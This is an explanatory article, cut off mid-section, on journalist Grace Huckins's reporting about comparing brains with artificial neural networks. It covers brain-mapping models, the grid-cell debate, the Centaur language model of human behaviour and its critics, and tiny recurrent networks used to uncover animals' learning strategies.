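# Grace Huckins on comparing brains and artificial neural networks

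## Grace Huckins and the comparison of brains with neural networks

Grace Huckins is a journalist who trained as a neuroscientist and reports on artificial intelligence for *MIT Technology Review*. Much of their writing compares the human brain with artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. Training on data sets the strengths of the connections. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are very large neural networks trained to predict text.

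The comparison of brains with neural networks dates to at least 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who were trying to describe the human nervous system, proposed treating each brain cell as a logic device that either turns on or does not. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces many of today's networks to that proposal. So the artificial neural network began as a theory of the brain, and engineers later adopted it. Many neuroscientists now want to know whether the engineers' networks can teach them anything about brains.

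### From brain scans to AI reporting

Huckins, who uses they/them pronouns, began a PhD in neuroscience and philosophy at Stanford in 2018. They worked on machine learning for brain imaging in Russell Poldrack's laboratory. They saw philosophy as part of the work because, as they told Hamilton in *Explaining the Brain* (2025), the brain is so complex that "we need to dream up new ways of doing science" to have any hope of understanding it. They submitted their dissertation in 2024 and then turned their research and writing to AI.

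Huckins won the 2024/25 Nine Dots Prize soon after. Entrants answer a set question, which that year was "Is data failing us?", and Huckins's answer beat more than 600 other entries. The award was US$100,000 and a book deal, according to Cambridge University Press's *Grace Huckins wins Nine Dots Prize*. The book, *The Prediction Revolution: AI and the Future of Science*, came out on 3 December 2026.

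Huckins makes the comparison most concisely in "How scientists are trying to use AI to unlock the human mind", a July 2025 article in *MIT Technology Review*. Two studies in *Nature* prompted the article. One turned an LLM into Centaur, a model of human behaviour, and the other used networks of only a few units. Before discussing the studies, Huckins lists what brains and networks have in common and how they differ.

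### What an artificial unit computes

It helps to see first how little a single unit does. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the constant and y the output. A common choice for f replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. For example, if a unit has inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and a constant of 1, the sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the output is 0. If the second weight is changed to −1, the output becomes 1. Training consists of a very large number of small changes like this, each of which makes the network's answer slightly less wrong. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and the largest version of Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024,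 has 405 billion of them.

Like an artificial unit, a living neuron gathers signals from many others and responds when they add up to enough, and McCulloch and Pitts captured this behavior. But a neuron sends brief electrical pulses whose timing can matter, while an artificial unit outputs a number. The neuron's branches do some processing before signals reach the cell body, and its connections work through many different chemicals. The brain also contains many types of cell, while a network typically repeats a few types of unit. Brains and networks probably learn differently too. According to the McGovern Institute, researchers at MIT point out that current AI does not necessarily use a learning algorithm that brains use.

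### The likenesses and the differences

Huckins names three similarities between brains and LLMs: both consist of a great many small parts, both produce language fluently and flexibly, and scientists barely understand how either works.

Some of these similarities are deeper than others. Many things consist of many small parts, and the parts of brains and neural networks are very different, so this similarity alone does not support many conclusions. It does suggest explaining both systems by looking at patterns across many units, because no single unit means much.

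Neuroscientists can study vision in monkeys and navigation in mice, but only humans talk. The Scientist's *What Can ChatGPT-like Language Models Tell Us About the Brain?* explains that researchers can rarely record from human brains with electrodes. They usually rely instead on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow as a stand-in for brain activity and lags behind it by seconds. A language model is therefore very useful to the field, even if it works differently from the brain, because researchers can stop, copy and alter it as they like. They cannot tell from its fluent output alone whether it does work differently.

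The third likeness is about scientists, who understand neither brains nor neural networks well. This is still roughly true. In October 2026, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models was understood, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026). Some people are more optimistic about interpretability, the research that tries to find out what the parts of a trained network compute. But brains are poorly understood partly because they are hard to measure, whereas a researcher can read every weight and output of a network exactly and still not know what the network is computing.

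Huckins stresses the differences in energy and data. A toddler learns to communicate from ordinary conversation on about a thousand calories a day, while technology companies go to extraordinary lengths to get electricity and text for their neural networks.

A toddler who eats a thousand food calories (kilocalories) a day takes in about 4.2 million joules, an average of about 48 watts for the whole child, not just the brain. Over three years, that is roughly 1.3 megawatt-hours. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million hours of chip time, on chips rated at 700 watts each. That comes to around 21,600 megawatt-hours before any cooling, or about as much energy as 17,000 toddlers use in three years.

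The gap in data is wider. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or perhaps 11 trillion words. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest for training language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Llama 3.1 was trained on at least 100,000 times as many.

Both ratios somewhat overstate the child's advantage. Word counts leave out what children learn from seeing, touching and being answered, and children start with a brain that evolution has already shaped. A trained model also stores far more facts than any toddler knows, and one round of training can serve millions of users. Still, corrections for these differences would have to be enormous to close a gap of five orders of magnitude. It seems safe to conclude that LLMs do not acquire language the way children do, however they use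 it afterwards.

### Comparing a network with brain recordings

Even so, Huckins reports that many neuroscientists think building brainlike networks is one of the most promising paths for their field. Researchers had long hoped that neuroscience would help AI. In 2017, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, argued that a better understanding of brains could play a vital role in building intelligent machines. Language models then succeeded without that understanding. In *Using Deep Learning to Uncover the Brain*, Woods (2026) describes Christopher Wang, a graduate student at MIT who now uses what has worked in artificial networks to try to understand the brain.

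The practical appeal of neural network models is clear in hearing research. Josh McDermott's group at MIT has models that recognise speech, locate sounds and detect changes in pitch. The McGovern Institute describes such models as far more reliable representations of human perception than anything researchers could build a few years ago. Unlike a list of brain regions, a network that performs a task provides a possible explanation of how the brain does it.

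But how would one tell whether a network resembles a brain? There is no unit number 4,071 in the brain to compare with unit number 4,071 in the network. The standard solution is to put a second, separate model between the two, a mapping model. With language and fMRI it goes like this:

1. A person in a scanner reads several hundred sentences, and researchers record the response of each small patch of brain to each sentence.
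2. The researchers feed the same sentences to the network and save the outputs of its units.
3. Using only some of the sentences, they fit the mapping model, usually a linear regression. It predicts the response of a patch as a weighted sum of the units' outputs, r = c + v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + …, and the fit picks the v's that work best.
4. They freeze those weights, predict the responses to the remaining sentences, and check how closely the predictions track the measurements.
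5. Because recordings are noisy, they often compare the score with a ceiling, such as how well one person's or animal's recordings predict another's.

The network doesn't need to have been trained on any brain data. All the fitting to the brain happens in step 3, so a good score depends on both the network and the mapping.

Such scores can lead to experiments. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues used a model to produce sentences that should raise or lower activity in a reader's brain. When they scanned people reading the sentences, activity changed as the model had predicted, according to Quanta Magazine's *How AI Models Are Helping to Understand and Control the Brain* (2025). This test is much harder to pass than one on held-out data, because the researchers chose the sentences to push brain activity in a given direction. But it still tests what the brain will do, and two quite different mechanisms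 could pass it.

### Eleven thousand networks and the grid cell

The most thorough warning about this line of work comes from research on navigation. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex of mammals that fire whenever the animal stands at any corner of an imaginary triangular lattice on the floor. Several groups had trained networks on path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own speed and direction, and had found units with grid-like firing. These results seemed to suggest that brains have grid cells because they do path integration.

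*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, presented by Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete in 2022, examined how often networks trained to navigate develop anything like grid cells. The researchers trained more than 11,000 networks to track a path through a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, the training method and the form in which the network had to report its position. Most networks learned the task, but few developed grid-like units, even though the researchers counted a network as a possible success if a single unit passed the threshold and concentrated their search on settings that had worked before.

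Whether the networks developed grids depended on how they reported their position. Grids did not appear in networks that gave their position as plain coordinates, or in networks whose output units each responded to one spot with a simple bump of activity. They appeared when a ring of inhibition surrounded each output unit's bump, and then only for particular shapes of bump and ring. The width the programmer chose determined the grid's spacing. Real grid cells come in several modules, each with a spacing about 1.4 times that of the last, but the networks produced only one module. When the researchers made the output units more like real place cells (neurons that fire at particular locations, in patches of varied size and number), the networks tracked position just as well, but the grids vanished.

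So it seems the modelers had put the grid in by hand, more or less without realizing it. Schaeffer and colleagues also argue more generally that finding the brain's solution in a network does not reveal the brain's task, since many different tasks can have the same solution. Even a network given the right task may solve it differently from the brain, since one task can have many solutions.

Schaeffer and colleagues end their paper by asking why networks with so few realistic grid cells could predict brain recordings so well. In 2021, Aran Nayebi and colleagues had reported that networks of this type predicted recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that some networks simply give the regression more independent activity patterns to combine. Among the architectures they tried, those with more such patterns did have higher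 published scores. They call this result preliminary, and it is only a correlation, but two other groups found similar results in monkey vision and human hearing. If the conjecture is right, a high score may reflect the variety of a network's activity patterns more than any detailed resemblance to the brain.

Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had built some of the networks in question, disputed the verdict on grid cells in late 2022, replying that grids appear exactly when their theory predicts they should. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, sets out that theory, in which hexagonal grids come from training on path integration when firing rates cannot go below zero and the outputs have the right structure. It also reports that their trained models fit neural recordings significantly better than hand-designed ones.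 Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that networks almost never learn grid-like tuning unless researchers insert it by means unrelated to path integration.

There is less disagreement here about what the networks do than the tone suggests. Both camps hold that grids depend on the form of the outputs. Sorscher's group can fairly say that a theory which states its conditions is not refuted by runs outside them, though Schaeffer's group found that most networks failed to grow proper grids even inside the region the theory allows. The harder problem for Sorscher's group is that real place cells lack the inhibitory ring and are anything but uniform. That leaves them with a good account of when such networks make grids and a weaker one of why mice do. (Ila Fiete, the senior author of the warning, is also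 an author of the main rival theory of grid cells, which the warning holds up as the standard to meet. This doesn't touch the simulations.)

### Prediction and understanding

Huckins is most interested in the gap between predicting a system and understanding it. They use "prediction" to mean correctly saying what a system will do, whether or not one knows why, and "understanding" to mean knowing how and why the system does it, in terms a person can follow. A good example of the gap is a network that predicts a mouse's neural activity almost as well as another mouse's does, while experts disagree about what can be learned from it about mice.

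The distinction came from Huckins's own laboratory work. Researchers in brain imaging often train a program to predict something about a person from a scan, such as personality, intelligence or a psychiatric diagnosis. Huckins said in Stanford University's *Is data advancing science at the cost of deeper insight?* that some of these predictions have obvious value, because perfectly predicting the best psychiatric drug for a given patient would change lives. Predicting whether someone has depression seemed less valuable to them. An interview finds that out more cheaply and easily, and the prediction doesn't reveal much about how depression works in the brain, partly because the programs are so hard to interpret.

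The Society for Neuroscience's *AI Models Map the Brain* describes Ayumu Yamashita's diagnostic model for depression, which uses fMRI measurements of how activity in different brain regions is correlated. There are more than 100,000 possible connections. Yamashita aims to base diagnosis on biology instead of symptoms, which psychiatrists might understandably want. But a diagnosis based on so many connections doesn't explain the illness, and if the model's developers judge it by its agreement with existing diagnoses, they will have difficulty improving on those diagnoses.

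Huckins tried to do better in their own research. *Generative dynamical models for classification of rsfMRI data* (Huckins and Poldrack, 2024) uses hidden Markov models to classify resting-state scans, which record the brain while a person lies in the scanner with no task. A hidden Markov model assumes that the brain switches among a handful of hidden states, each with its typical pattern of activity, and it contains a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other one. The first test used scans of Poldrack, who had gone without food or coffee before the Tuesday scans and had both before the Thursday scans. The researchers fitted one model to each kind of day and labeled each new scan according to which model made it more probable.

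In the version that was easiest to interpret, the two models differed only in their probabilities of switching between states. With five states, that version was right about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the difference between the models seemed to lie mainly in two of the states. Both states involved strong activity in the salience network, a set of brain regions associated with noticing what matters. Huckins and Poldrack suggest that caffeine changed how much Poldrack attended to the surroundings, though they call this idea highly speculative.

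The readable version did less well on other tests. On 12 scans held out for a final check, its best score was 76%, against 94% for models whose parameters were all free to differ. In a second test, identifying which of 100 people a scan came from, it scored between 5% and 20%, while a different model with many more parameters reached about 90%. The size of these gaps may be misleading, because 12 scans are very few and the two datasets were processed differently. It is also uncertain whether the readable parts describe the brain, since caffeine affects blood vessels and fMRI measures blood flow. No particular number of states fitted best, so Huckins and Poldrack conclude that resting brains do not intrinsically move among a set number of states, such as five.

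Huckins's *The Prediction Revolution* (2026) extends the distinction from brain imaging to science as a whole. According to the publisher's description, prediction and understanding went together for centuries, but AI tools have now separated them. Scientists have already used these "oracles" to design drug candidates and to help paralysed people speak again. This raises the question of whether scientists should still seek to understand the universe if prediction alone can do so much for people.

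This history is a bit too neat. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from records of earlier ones, and doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts. But Huckins's argument depends only on the weaker claim that prediction without understanding used to be hard to get and is becoming routine.

Huckins briefly gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Huckins told Stanford University that "no one understands how it works", yet its predictions are accurate and useful, for instance in designing small proteins that might improve cancer treatment. Huckins doesn't think such a system has to be bad for understanding. A biologist testing a hypothesis about protein folding once needed laborious laboratory work to get the data, and can now use structures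 from AlphaFold instead. But the practical benefits no longer depend on that research, and Huckins worries that science may give understanding a lower priority once it can deliver so many benefits without it.

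## A language model as a model of the human mind

Psychologists usually describe behaviour with cognitive models, short sets of equations for how a person or animal turns experience into choices. A cognitive model typically covers one kind of task, so a good model of gambling is no help with memory tests. Centaur, the main case in Huckins's July 2025 article, is an attempt to cover all such tasks with a single LLM. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe making Centaur by further training a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on records of people's behaviour in experiments.

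The extra training was necessary because LLMs are not very good at imitating people. According to Huckins, this is because they behave logically where people abandon logic, such as in casinos. Companies may make this worse when they turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a helpful assistant. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026), a later study led by Marcel Binz, compared base models from three families with their finished versions. The finished versions were consistently worse at predicting people's choices. But even a base model has probably been trained on very little text resembling a record of one person pressing buttons a hundred times in a row.

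### Turning experiments into text

Binz and colleagues compiled a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They wrote out each person's session in ordinary language, including the instructions, what the person saw on each trial, which key they pressed and what they won. Much of the dataset is about learning and decision-making, and it leaves out experiments that can't be adequately put into words.

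They then fine-tuned Llama, which means they trained it further on this smaller, specialised dataset. The model reads a session up to a choice and gives each possible next word a probability. Training raises the probability of the key that the person pressed. The researchers counted only errors in predicting people's choices, so training did not reward the model for reproducing the instructions.

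They also left Llama's own parameters alone and trained a small addition to each layer:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

X is the layer's input, Y is its output, W is the frozen weights, and L₁ and L₂ are two tables of new weights. The constant α scales the new weights' contribution to the output. If a layer has 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W holds 64 million numbers. L₁ has 8 columns and L₂ has 8 rows, so together they hold 128,000. Across the whole model, the new weights came to roughly 100 million parameters, or 0.15% of Llama's size. Training took about five days on one chip.

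### What the scores mean

Suppose someone plays two slot machines over and over. A standard cognitive model for this, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, keeps a value Q for each machine, which is a running estimate of how well it pays. After each play, the value of that machine moves part of the way towards the result:

new Q = Q + a(r − Q)

Here r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and a is the learning rate. With Q = 0.5, a = 0.2 and a win, Q becomes 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the other machine stands at 0.5, the model gives the better machine this probability:

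p = e^(βQ₁) / (e^(βQ₁) + e^(βQ₂))

The number β is the choice sensitivity. At zero the model picks at random, and at high values it nearly always picks the better machine. With β = 5, p is 0.62. If the person chooses the better machine, the model's score for that choice is −ln 0.62, or about 0.47. If the person chooses the other one, the score is −ln 0.38, or about 0.97. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives both machines even odds scores 0.69 on every choice. A model's overall score is the average over all the choices.

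Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on data from the rest. They then tested it on experiments unlike any in Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

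Only scores in the same row are comparable, because the tasks offer different numbers of options. In the first row, a score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the cognitive models and 56% for Llama. Over 100 choices, the person's actual sequence is about 160,000 times more probable under Centaur than under the cognitive models. Centaur beat the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments compared. Untuned Llama came within 0.02 of the models that psychologists had designed for the purpose, although it is supposedly a poor imitator.

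The cognitive models were at a disadvantage, though, because Binz and colleagues fitted each one once, to all the training participants together. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists typically fit such models to one individual at a time.

The game with a new story was the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to one place and sometimes to another, and a second choice there may win a reward. Psych-101 contains a version with spaceships, and the test version had magic carpets. Another test used three slot machines, whereas Psych-101 only has games with two or with more than three. Centaur had a very large lead on that test, but over a cognitive model that barely beat random guessing, which scores 1.10 with three options. The researchers had taken the cognitive model's parameters from a two-machine game, and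 those parameters didn't work well with three. Centaur's result on the logic test is perhaps more impressive, since Psych-101 contained no logic problems, though there was no cognitive model to compare it with.

### From good predictions to a shared mechanism

The argument that Centaur can teach us about the mind goes roughly like this:

1. Centaur predicts human behaviour well.
2. A model that predicts behaviour this well probably works somewhat as the mind does.
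3. Researchers can find out how Centaur works.

If all three are true, studying Centaur is a way of studying the mind. Binz and colleagues more cautiously propose to look inside Centaur for hypotheses, which experiments on people would then test. But the hypotheses would be no better than guesses unless good prediction were at least some evidence of a shared mechanism.

Olivia Guest, a computational cognitive scientist at Radboud University, doubts that the language model Centaur is a model of the human mind. In Huckins's article, she compares it to a calculator. A calculator can predict what someone good at arithmetic will answer when asked to add two numbers, but nobody would learn how people add by studying one.

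Comparing Centaur to a calculator is a bit unfair, because a calculator predicts only right answers, while Centaur also predicts people's habits and mistakes. Fewer mechanisms produce the same mistakes than produce the same right answers. Centaur's mistakes would therefore be decent evidence that it shares a mechanism with people if it had made them without being trained on them, but Binz and colleagues trained it on millions of them.

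Huckins adds that Centaur has a billion times as many parameters as conventional models. If anything, this is an understatement, since Llama has 70 billion and the slot-machine model above has two or three. The researchers adjusted only about 100 million of Centaur's parameters, but that is still around ten for every choice in the data. Testing on new people shows that Centaur didn't simply memorise its training set, but it may still be able to behave in ways that humans don't.

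Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) make this second point well in *Not Even Wrong*. No serious theory of cognition allows memories to get easier to recall as time passes, or longer lists to be remembered better than shorter ones. They argue that Centaur could reproduce either pattern if trained on suitable data, and conclude that it models behaviour but not cognition. They didn't run that experiment, but it's hard to see why it would fail.

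Binz replies that Centaur does predict human behaviour better than other behaviour. One study had asked people to predict either other people's moves in economic games or those of an artificial player with matched statistics. People predicted the artificial player less accurately, and so did Centaur, which was right 64% of the time about humans and 35% about the artificial player. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur must have picked up on things that matter in human cognition. He may be right, but the result concerns Centaur after training on people, and Orr and colleagues' objection is about what the same network could have learned from other data.

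### The brain scans

Binz and colleagues also have evidence from brain scans, which they never used to train Centaur. Ninety-four people had played the two-step task during fMRI. For each person and brain region, the researchers fitted a model to predict the scans from a language model's activity. Centaur's activity predicted held-back scans better than Llama's in every layer they compared.

This is better evidence for a shared mechanism than the behavioural scores, but it's not strong. In a second dataset, from five people reading 1,000 sentences, fine-tuning improved the correlation by only 0.007, and the gain was not significant in any single layer. The researchers used this dataset mainly to check that fine-tuning hadn't worsened the match. They also report that a conventional cognitive model predicted the two-step scans much worse, which they attribute to the richness of Centaur's internal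 activity. That fits Schaeffer and colleagues' conjecture about grid-cell networks, but it doesn't obviously explain why Centaur beats Llama, since the two have nearly the same design.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to get similar results without fine-tuning. They gave other LLMs a description of how rewards in the two-step task work and had them play. Some of these models fit human choices almost as well as Centaur did, with no statistically significant difference, and their outputs also correlated highly with activity in human brain regions. Da Pelo and colleagues say that this is not a replication. They estimated choice probabilities by sampling and didn't use the models' internal activity. Their work therefore shows that a model can correlate highly with brain data without fine-tuning, but it doesn't explain Centaur's advantage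 over Llama.

In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers and colleagues complain that nobody put Centaur through severe tests. A severe test of a claim is one that could show that the claim is false, if it is (Error Statistics, *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, 2026). Scores for predicting people's choices don't severely test whether Centaur shares a mechanism with the human mind, because a model with a very different mechanism could get the same scores.

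### Opening the model, or working around it

Huckins also worries that even if Centaur does work somewhat like a mind, it might not help researchers understand the mind, because an enormous network may be almost as hard to understand. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, told The Brown Daily Herald much the same about AI models of the brain in general: "You can't explain one black box with another black box" (*AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say*, 2026).

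Pavlick sees some value in the project. A theory of how an AI system works would be a candidate theory of what happens in people, Pavlick said, and it is "pretty unlikely" that the two have nothing in common. Some researchers have started looking for similarities. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) fine-tunes a much smaller model to follow individuals across several tasks, and probes its internal activity for traces of their behavioural tendencies. Finding such a trace would show that the model contains the information, but not that it uses it.

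The most persuasive answer from Binz and colleagues doesn't require anyone to understand Centaur. They took an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. They used another LLM, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a strategy from the data: choose the product with more good ratings, and break ties by following the most reliable expert. Written as equations, this strategy fitted the choices better than the three in the original study. But its AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, was 181.7, while Centaur's was 72.5 (lower is better).

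So the researchers looked at the ten choices where Centaur's advantage was greatest. In these, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the tie-break with a blend:

value = σ × (ratings weighted 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − σ) × (number of good ratings)

If only the most reliable expert likes product A and the two least reliable like B, the tie-break rule always favours B, by two ratings to one. In the blend, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.375σ + 2(1 − σ), so the blend favours A once σ is above about 0.62. The new model had an AIC of 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's, and anyone can read it.

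Here Centaur only showed where the simple model was missing something predictable. People found the pattern and wrote the equation. The method mostly avoids Guest's objection because it would work even if Centaur's mechanism were nothing like a mind's. But this is only one example, with a simple task and an easily spotted pattern. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), researchers have since refined other interpretable models in the same way until the models approached Centaur's accuracy.

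### Taking the task away

Even this use depends on what information Centaur uses to make its predictions. Someone who has pressed the same key five times will often press it again, so a model could score well by tracking such habits while ignoring the experiment.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found signs that Centaur relies on a person's earlier choices rather than on the task. When they gave it only those choices and no task, it still beat the cognitive models. In other tasks, removing the earlier choices made it do worse than the cognitive models.

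Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order always to answer J, or deleted everything except the choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of LLMs' cognitive abilities, also found that Centaur often failed to follow instructions.

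The false instructions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the rest of the text showed a person who kept pressing other keys, and a good predictor of that person shouldn't answer J every time. Centaur also did better on every task with the real instructions than without them.

The widest test of the shortcut came from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They fine-tuned smaller LLMs on Psych-101 and then removed information step by step in 27 experiments. They measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing was left:

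R = (guessing score − score after removal) / (guessing score − original score)

Suppose guessing scores 0.69 and the model's score rises from 0.49 to 0.59 after the removal. R is then 0.5, because the model has kept half its advantage over guessing. Without the instructions, average R was still 0.84. It dropped to −0.12 when Oh and Gobet also replaced what people saw and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", and to −0.26 when they left only the choices.

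These models clearly use what happened in the experiment, and habit alone doesn't explain their accuracy. The same study found the history-only effect on two tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, so the earlier result seems to be real but not typical. However, a negative R means worse than guessing. A model that only lacked information could fall back on even odds, so some of the drop probably comes from giving it strange text. The models tested were also smaller ones related to Centaur, not Centaur itself.

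### Letting Centaur play

Russell Poldrack, whose laboratory Huckins had trained in, told The New York Times that Centaur was the first model to do all these tasks "in a way that's just like a human subject." The next month, Namazova and colleagues tested whether Centaur could stand in for a human subject.

Predicting a person's choices one at a time is easier than behaving like that person. Suppose the better of two slot machines becomes the worse one after 50 plays. A player who has been using it notices, changes machines on the 55th play and stays with the new one. A rule that always predicts the player's previous choice will be wrong only once, because each prediction is based on what the player really did last. If each prediction were based on the rule's own last choice instead, the rule would never change machines.

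Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play the games itself, feeding its own choices and winnings back into the text. In the game with the reversal, it switched only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Untuned Llama predicted people's choices less well but switched more convincingly. The players they compared Centaur with were simulations using the Rescorla–Wagner rule, though real people also switch within several trials. In a second game, people explore more when they have six choices ahead of them than when they have one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model, but didn't show this pattern in its own play. In a card-sorting test from outside Psych-101, the specialised model was better at both prediction and play.

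Binz and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite for the exploration game. In their simulations, Centaur averaged 54.12 points to people's 52.78 and explored in a similar way. The similar scores are weak evidence that Centaur plays like a person, because many strategies earn about the same. The disagreement about exploration is more serious. The two groups used different measures, which may account for some of it, but a stand-in for human participants should match people on both.

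Bowers and colleagues gave Centaur simpler tests. According to O'Grady's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news article in *Science*, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven, and could respond in a millisecond when prompted to. The reaction time seems a weak objection, since a text model has no human reaction time to measure. The digit recall matters more, because the limits of memory are among the main things a theory of the mind has to explain, and Centaur has no equivalent of forgetting, since it has access to every earlier word of its text.

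### How Huckins's doubts have held up

Part of the parameter gap is unnecessary. Oh and Gobet matched their own reproduction of Centaur on new people using a model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many. But larger models were clearly better on 18 experiments that none of the models had seen. Fine-tuning also helped less on those experiments, where only three of their fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best untuned one. Even 0.6 billion parameters is more than a hundred million times what a typical cognitive model has, so shrinking the network this far doesn't make it interpretable.

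Huckins's doubt that these models work the way the mind does has held up well. Work since July 2025 has mostly answered the criticism that they ignore the task, but a model can use the same information as a person and process it very differently. Oh and Gobet defend the models but say they "are not theories of cognition". They recommend using them to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, so that psychologists can see how far their own equations fall short. Huckins's doubt about learning from a model's internal workings also stands, since the clearest insight so far came from Centaur's predictions instead.

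Huckins may have been too generous in suggesting that scientists could pilot experiments on Centaur before paying human participants. This use seemed safe because it seemed to require only prediction, but a pilot study needs a model that can complete a whole experiment by itself. Namazova and colleagues found that when Centaur did this, its behavior could fail to show the effects the experiments were designed to measure.

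## Getting understanding out of a network that predicts well

Huckins reports two ways to get an explanation out of a network that only makes predictions. Their July 2025 article describes networks so small that a person can follow everything they do. An excerpt from their book, which *MIT Technology Review* published on 30 November 2026 as "AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?", describes an attempt to teach people what a large network has learned.

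### A memory made of one number

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained networks, often with only one to four units, to predict the choices of individual animals and people. The networks are recurrent, meaning that each unit's value carries over from one step to the next and serves as a memory. Before each choice, the network receives the subject's previous choice and its outcome, updates its units, and assigns each option a probability. A network with one unit stores everything it keeps about the past in a single number, h.

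Leaving out some detail, the unit updates like this:

new h = (1 − z)h + zn

Here n is a proposed new value, and z, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how far h moves towards it. The Rescorla–Wagner rule has the same form when rearranged as new Q = (1 − a)Q + ar. In that rule a is constant, but the network recomputes z and n each time from the last outcome and h, so it can learn fast in some situations and slowly in others. This flexibility requires more parameters. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80, while a typical cognitive model has 2 to 10.

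The choices came from earlier studies of six reward-learning tasks. In the simplest, one of two options gives a reward more often, and the better option changes without warning. Another is the two-step task from Centaur's tests, simplified so that only the first choice matters. A harder version also changes which option leads where. Monkeys, rats and mice did these three tasks, typically over thousands of trials each. People did the other three, which had more options or more stages, with 918 to 1,961 participants in each dataset.

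The tiny networks predicted the animals' choices better than any of more than 30 cognitive models on trials not used for fitting. Two units were enough for the monkeys and rats, and four for the mice on the hardest task. Larger networks did no better. The gains were consistent, though Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that some were small.

With so many more parameters, the networks might have been fitting noise. To check, the researchers generated artificial choices from cognitive models and trained networks on them. The networks predicted these choices as well as the model that produced them, and no better. So real animals seem to do something that the standard equations leave out.

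### Reading a strategy off a graph

With a single unit, one can plot the whole strategy. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities the network gives to the two options, and define the preference as

L = ln(p₁/p₂)

L is zero when the subject has no preference and positive when it favours option 1. For each trial, the researchers plotted L on the horizontal axis and the change in L after the outcome on the vertical axis. The points fall on four curves, one for each combination of option and result (rewarded or unrewarded).

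If the learning rate is fixed, each curve is a straight line:

change in L = a(L* − L)

L* is the preference the subject would settle on if the same thing kept happening. Suppose the learning rate a is 0.2 and repeated wins on option 1 would bring L to 2, so L* is 2. A win then adds 0.4 when L is 0, and 0.8 when L is −2. If the plot instead shows 0.4 at the first point and 1.6 at the second, the learning rate is 0.2 at the first and 0.4 at the second, so no single value of a can produce both.

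The curves for one monkey bent, which means its learning rate depended on how strongly it already preferred an option. None of the cognitive models in the comparison had this feature. Researchers already knew about adaptive learning rates, but people designing models for these tasks had overlooked them.

The graph also helps to choose between existing theories. The monkeys' two options gave a reward 70% and 30% of the time. An ideal reasoner who knows this should treat no reward from option 1 exactly like a reward from option 2, because both shift the odds towards option 2 by a factor of 7 to 3. The monkey's curves for these two events didn't match. Going unrewarded mostly moved the monkey towards having no preference, as it does in simple reward learning.

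A network with two units revealed how this might happen. In a common kind of cognitive model, the value of an option that fails to pay drifts towards zero. In the network fitted to the monkey, it drifted towards the value of the other option:

new Q₁ = Q₁ + a(Q₂ − Q₁)

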